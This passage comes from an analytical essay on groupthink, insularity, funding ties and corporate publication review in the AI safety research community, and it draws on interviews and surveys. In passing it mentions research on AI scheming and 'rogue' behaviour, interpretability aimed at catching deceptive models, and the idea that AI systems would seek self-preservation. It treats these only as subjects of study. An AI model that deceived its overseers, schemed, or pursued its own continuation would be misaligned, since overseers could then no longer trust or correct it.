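| Relies too much on abstract argument | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Communicates badly with the public | 6 |
| Helped to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
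| Too close to those companies | 3 |
| Neglected public opinion and policy | 3 |

The eight who called the community insular meant different things. Two said it had dismissed AI ethics researchers too quickly, and two wanted more contact with universities. Others complained about jargon, or about computer scientists who ignore the social sciences. Holly Elmore suspected that rationalists kept the community insular deliberately because they wanted to work only with people who shared their views.

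Complaints about a lack of independent thought mostly concerned deference. Alex Turner objected to "hero worship" of figures such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and another researcher, Ole Jorgensen, thought many people deferred without realising it. This resembles the pattern in the medical subfields where newcomers stayed away until a star scientist died.

Ben Cottier came closest to blaming outsiders. He said critics of AI safety might be getting more adversarial, and he urged the community not to respond in the same way. He worried about polarisation and the quality of public argument, but did not say that anyone had dropped or hidden an idea.

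Richard Ngo suggested that the community was partly responsible for the hostility towards it. He thought outsiders distrusted it because it sought too much money, influence and secrecy, and favoured people worried about AI risk when giving out jobs and grants. If he is right, this favouritism could have both made the community more uniform and provoked its opponents. Uniformity and conflict would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

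The respondents also criticised people on both sides of their own position. Four thought that some voices, including Yudkowsky and PauseAI, pushed extreme or strange views, and five regretted that the community had helped to start OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Many made their criticisms under their own names, which is hard to reconcile with a community that suppresses internal criticism, although the people most afraid to speak may have declined to be interviewed.

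### Why researchers turned away from theory

The interviews also help explain why theory lost ground to experiments. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that the theory-only projects of the past "did not work that well", and he expected the same of current ones. Jamie Bernardi thought the early theorists had wrongly expected an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's systems get their abilities from enormous amounts of data.

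Evan Hubinger defended the older work. He told McLean that when MIRI did much of it, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He now thinks the best work is all experimental.

Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree about whether the theory was worth doing, but both attribute the shift to results and the arrival of better models. This is evidence that learning contributed to the shift. Theorists who lost jobs or grants might explain it differently, and the absence of MIRI's staff matters most here. Adam Gleave, who also prefers experiments, warned that the field could go too far in that direction.

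### How newcomers pick up shared assumptions

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in First Monday in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community reproduces itself. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where the community reproduces itself. Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, lists these as web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

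Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on AI risk. The student gets a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the community's forums, all without anyone ordering the student to believe anything.

Assumptions can spread along such a path in several ways. A career adviser who recommends one job over another has already judged which problems matter more. Forecasters who argue about when human-level AI will arrive may stop asking whether it will. Safety papers on the forums mostly reach readers who know the same earlier work. Prize organisers choose the question that entrants address.

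Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her colleagues started the study in 2022 because Bankman-Fried's money was about to strengthen an already tight-knit group. She said some computer science professors used his grants to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester, without looking into the ideas behind the money. She also kept meeting people who wore effective altruist merchandise and told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. If that is common, counting members will overstate how much they agree.

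Ahmed also saw forum users advise each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. The health researchers in Kempner's survey similarly hid sensitive words. But Ahmed doesn't say whom the forum users wanted to avoid offending, and the collapse of FTX gave them a good reason to hide the connection that had nothing to do with accelerationists. She presents money and ideology as the forces that hold the community together.

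The study can't show whether the community became more uniform, because it describes one period and has no comparison group. It also concentrates on places the community built to spread its ideas, where agreement should be highest. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* criticizes the study more mildly, for describing habits without proposing minimum standards for research. The paper also cites a 2025 warning by a critic named Williams that deference to high-status people could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas".

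Émile Torres, who spoke on the same podcast, left the wider movement after ten years. Torres had worked largely on AI safety and now concentrates on AI ethics. Torres objects to the movement's hope of replacing humanity with an enhanced "post-human" species, and to its neglect of feminist, indigenous and other views of the future. Torres also traces the leading AI companies and the people who warn about AI to the same set of ideologies, so this account does not involve a fight between safety advocates and accelerationists.

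### Friends, funders and forum posts

Transformer, an online publication about AI, published *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in late 2025. The article describes how the community works day to day. It criticizes the ties between funders and researchers, even though Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving.

Many safety researchers post their findings on LessWrong because peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, heard other reasons when he asked non-academic researchers why they avoided the usual venues. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, or were too busy.

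Hiring works in a similar way. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, said it was much easier to message someone he already knew than to check a stranger from the internet. This convenience can produce homophily even if he doesn't prefer people who agree with him, because a team recruited from people he knows will probably share many of his assumptions.

The article's example of overlapping circles is METR, a testing group that began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. The reporter's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith.

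Such ties are unsurprising in a field that worked almost alone for close to a decade. New recruits could loosen them, and applications to the MATS training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. But MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, and its mentors may choose applicants who think as they do.

In December 2021, before the conflict, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*. *Democratising Risk* argued that a narrow, techno-utopian approach dominated the study of existential risk. Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She said some colleagues had tried to stop them publishing it, largely for fear of offending funders. She also said some of the same people had told them the criticism was wrong because the community was already diverse and welcomed critics.

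Cremer gave only her side, and some of the colleagues she described may simply have thought the paper was weak. Her account also can't show how common such pressure was. But e/acc emerged five months later, so fear of funders was already discouraging some criticism before accelerationists organised.

### What companies allow researchers to publish

Employers can restrict research more directly than friends or funders. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. The review also affected which projects people took on, he said, since few want to spend months on something they may not be able to publish.

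A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about AI's dangers had to meet a much higher standard than claims about how good it would be. If so, the review biases the public record towards optimism, besides slowing publication. McLean adds that contracts limit what some staff can say about their employers, in some cases for life.

These are the clearest reports of self-censorship from within AI safety, and they concern commercial interests. DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their rules from around 2022, when they began turning research into products. The e/acc movement began the same year, so comparing papers from before and after 2022 would mix the two causes. Checking when reviewers became stricter could help separate them, because if politics also mattered, this should have happened during fights such as the one over SB 1047 as well as before product launches.

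### Crowding into interpretability

Researchers also disagree about why so many of their colleagues work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Specialists in language processing complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers ignore the main academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote in 2024 that people's reasons for joining the field included students' need for advisers and funders' need for grant recipients.

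There are also scientific reasons to work on interpretability. Hubinger told McLean that someone trying to prevent deceptive models needs a way to see whether a change has helped, and that interpretability could provide one. McLean's respondents named it among the research directions that excited them most. Even then, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted more effort to go into testing models from the outside.

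We can't tell from this how much of the growth came from fashion and how much from judgment, since a researcher who was following Anthropic's lead would probably give the same reasons as Hubinger. In late 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work, which would be harder to do in a field locked into one approach.

### Groupthink in research on scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, directly raises the charge of groupthink. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and saw human abilities in animals that had learned something simpler.

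According to a passage quoted by Transformer, most papers that report "rogue" behaviour come from a small, overlapping set of people who expect superhuman AI soon. Because they are sincerely worried, they may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox that Summerfield and his colleagues want more rigour because they take the danger seriously. Summerfield worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, so the criticism came from inside the field.

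Independent checks would catch this sort of bias, but they seem to be rare. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. One person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

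The bias that Summerfield and colleagues describe comes from fear of AI and a shared set of beliefs, and it would exist even if the community had no opponents. Conflict could make it worse if researchers hesitated to retract an alarming result because accelerationists would then mock it. That would be worth testing, for example by comparing how quickly people correct errors in alarming and reassuring papers.

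### The gap between safety and ethics researchers

*Studying People to Study AI*, from August 2026, is the most recent account of what divides the field. It surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why so few safety studies involve human participants, even though the research aims to protect humans. It recruited mainly from a 2026 conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together.

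The survey asked how much various obstacles had affected respondents, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

| Obstacle to research with people | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

Researchers named time and money as their main constraints, and few reported much harm to their careers. One had to abandon a neuroscience study with an estimated cost of $300,000, while another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. A researcher who has to publish often has reason to choose computational work even without a political motive.

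Researchers across disciplines largely agreed on how serious different risks were, including human extinction, but differed over how to study them. Those who combine social and technical methods rated studies with people 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives. For technical researchers considering the same problem, the gap was 0.32 points smaller, and it shrank by another 0.33 points for distant risks. The model therefore implies that technical researchers see almost no advantage (0.09 points) in using studies with people to research extinction.

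Some interviewees hid their interests from their supervisors. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared only about benchmark scores and building human-level AI, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the work looking like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. Neither mentioned accelerationists.

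There was little sign that a common enemy had brought safety and ethics researchers together. One interviewee said that at the conference "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that attempts to bridge the two sides "didn't quite work this year". Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the other researchers. These findings count against the prediction that joint work increases under threat, although a single conference can't show a trend.

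None of the twelve obstacles listed in the questionnaire concerned political attacks, so respondents had no chance to blame them. The interviews were more open, and people brought up advisers, companies and grant agencies unprompted. But 71 percent of the sample worked in universities, where the conflict probably has less effect than in policy groups or AI companies. The interviewees were also volunteers, most of whom already had some experience of research with people.

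### Measuring how widely opinions differ

Surveys could measure the spread of opinion more precisely than interviews, but the existing ones are hard to compare. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for the company AE Studio (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). Respondents generally did not expect human-level AI within five years.

It is unclear how well the survey respondents represented the field. One person doubted that the label "alignment researcher" applied to them and had taken part mainly because each completed survey earned a $40 donation, which could go to a training programme with an uncertain future. Another complained that the survey was long and full of uninteresting questions. If busy senior researchers gave up for that reason, the results overrepresent newcomers.

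*Community polls on alignment controversies II* put the same questions to EA Forum readers and to a panel of 15 researchers. It explains that people its organisers had talked to held "very different intuitions" about where the community stood. Researchers who don't know what their colleagues think can easily fall into pluralistic ignorance, even if nobody has threatened them.

Concern about AI is also common outside the community. In a broader survey of AI experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, so safety researchers' agreement on that point is poor evidence that they have united in response to factional conflict. Only 21 percent of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. The least worried experts knew least about such concepts.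 They might worry more if they read more about the subject, or they might have read little because they find it unconvincing.

None of these surveys collected answers to the same questions from the same or similar people before and after 2022, so they can't show whether opinion has narrowed. Repeating a survey from before 2022 would be enough to show this, since researchers could then calculate Simpson's index for each question at both dates.

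Opinions that researchers keep to themselves are harder to measure, but one established method is the list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "faster AI development would make the world safer". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 percent of respondents agree with the sensitive statement. If only 12 percent say so when asked directly, about 18 percent agree with it but don't say so.

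Surveying enough people would be difficult in a field this small. If individual counts vary with a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 125 gives a margin of error of about 35 percentage points, which is larger than the effect in the example. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 1,500 respondents.

A cheaper method is to ask researchers anonymously for their opinion and what share of their colleagues they think agree with them. If 30 percent doubted that extinction was likely, but those doubters guessed on average that only 10 percent did, they would probably feel more alone than they were. The same survey could ask doubters whether accelerationists, colleagues, funders or employers had made them reluctant to speak.
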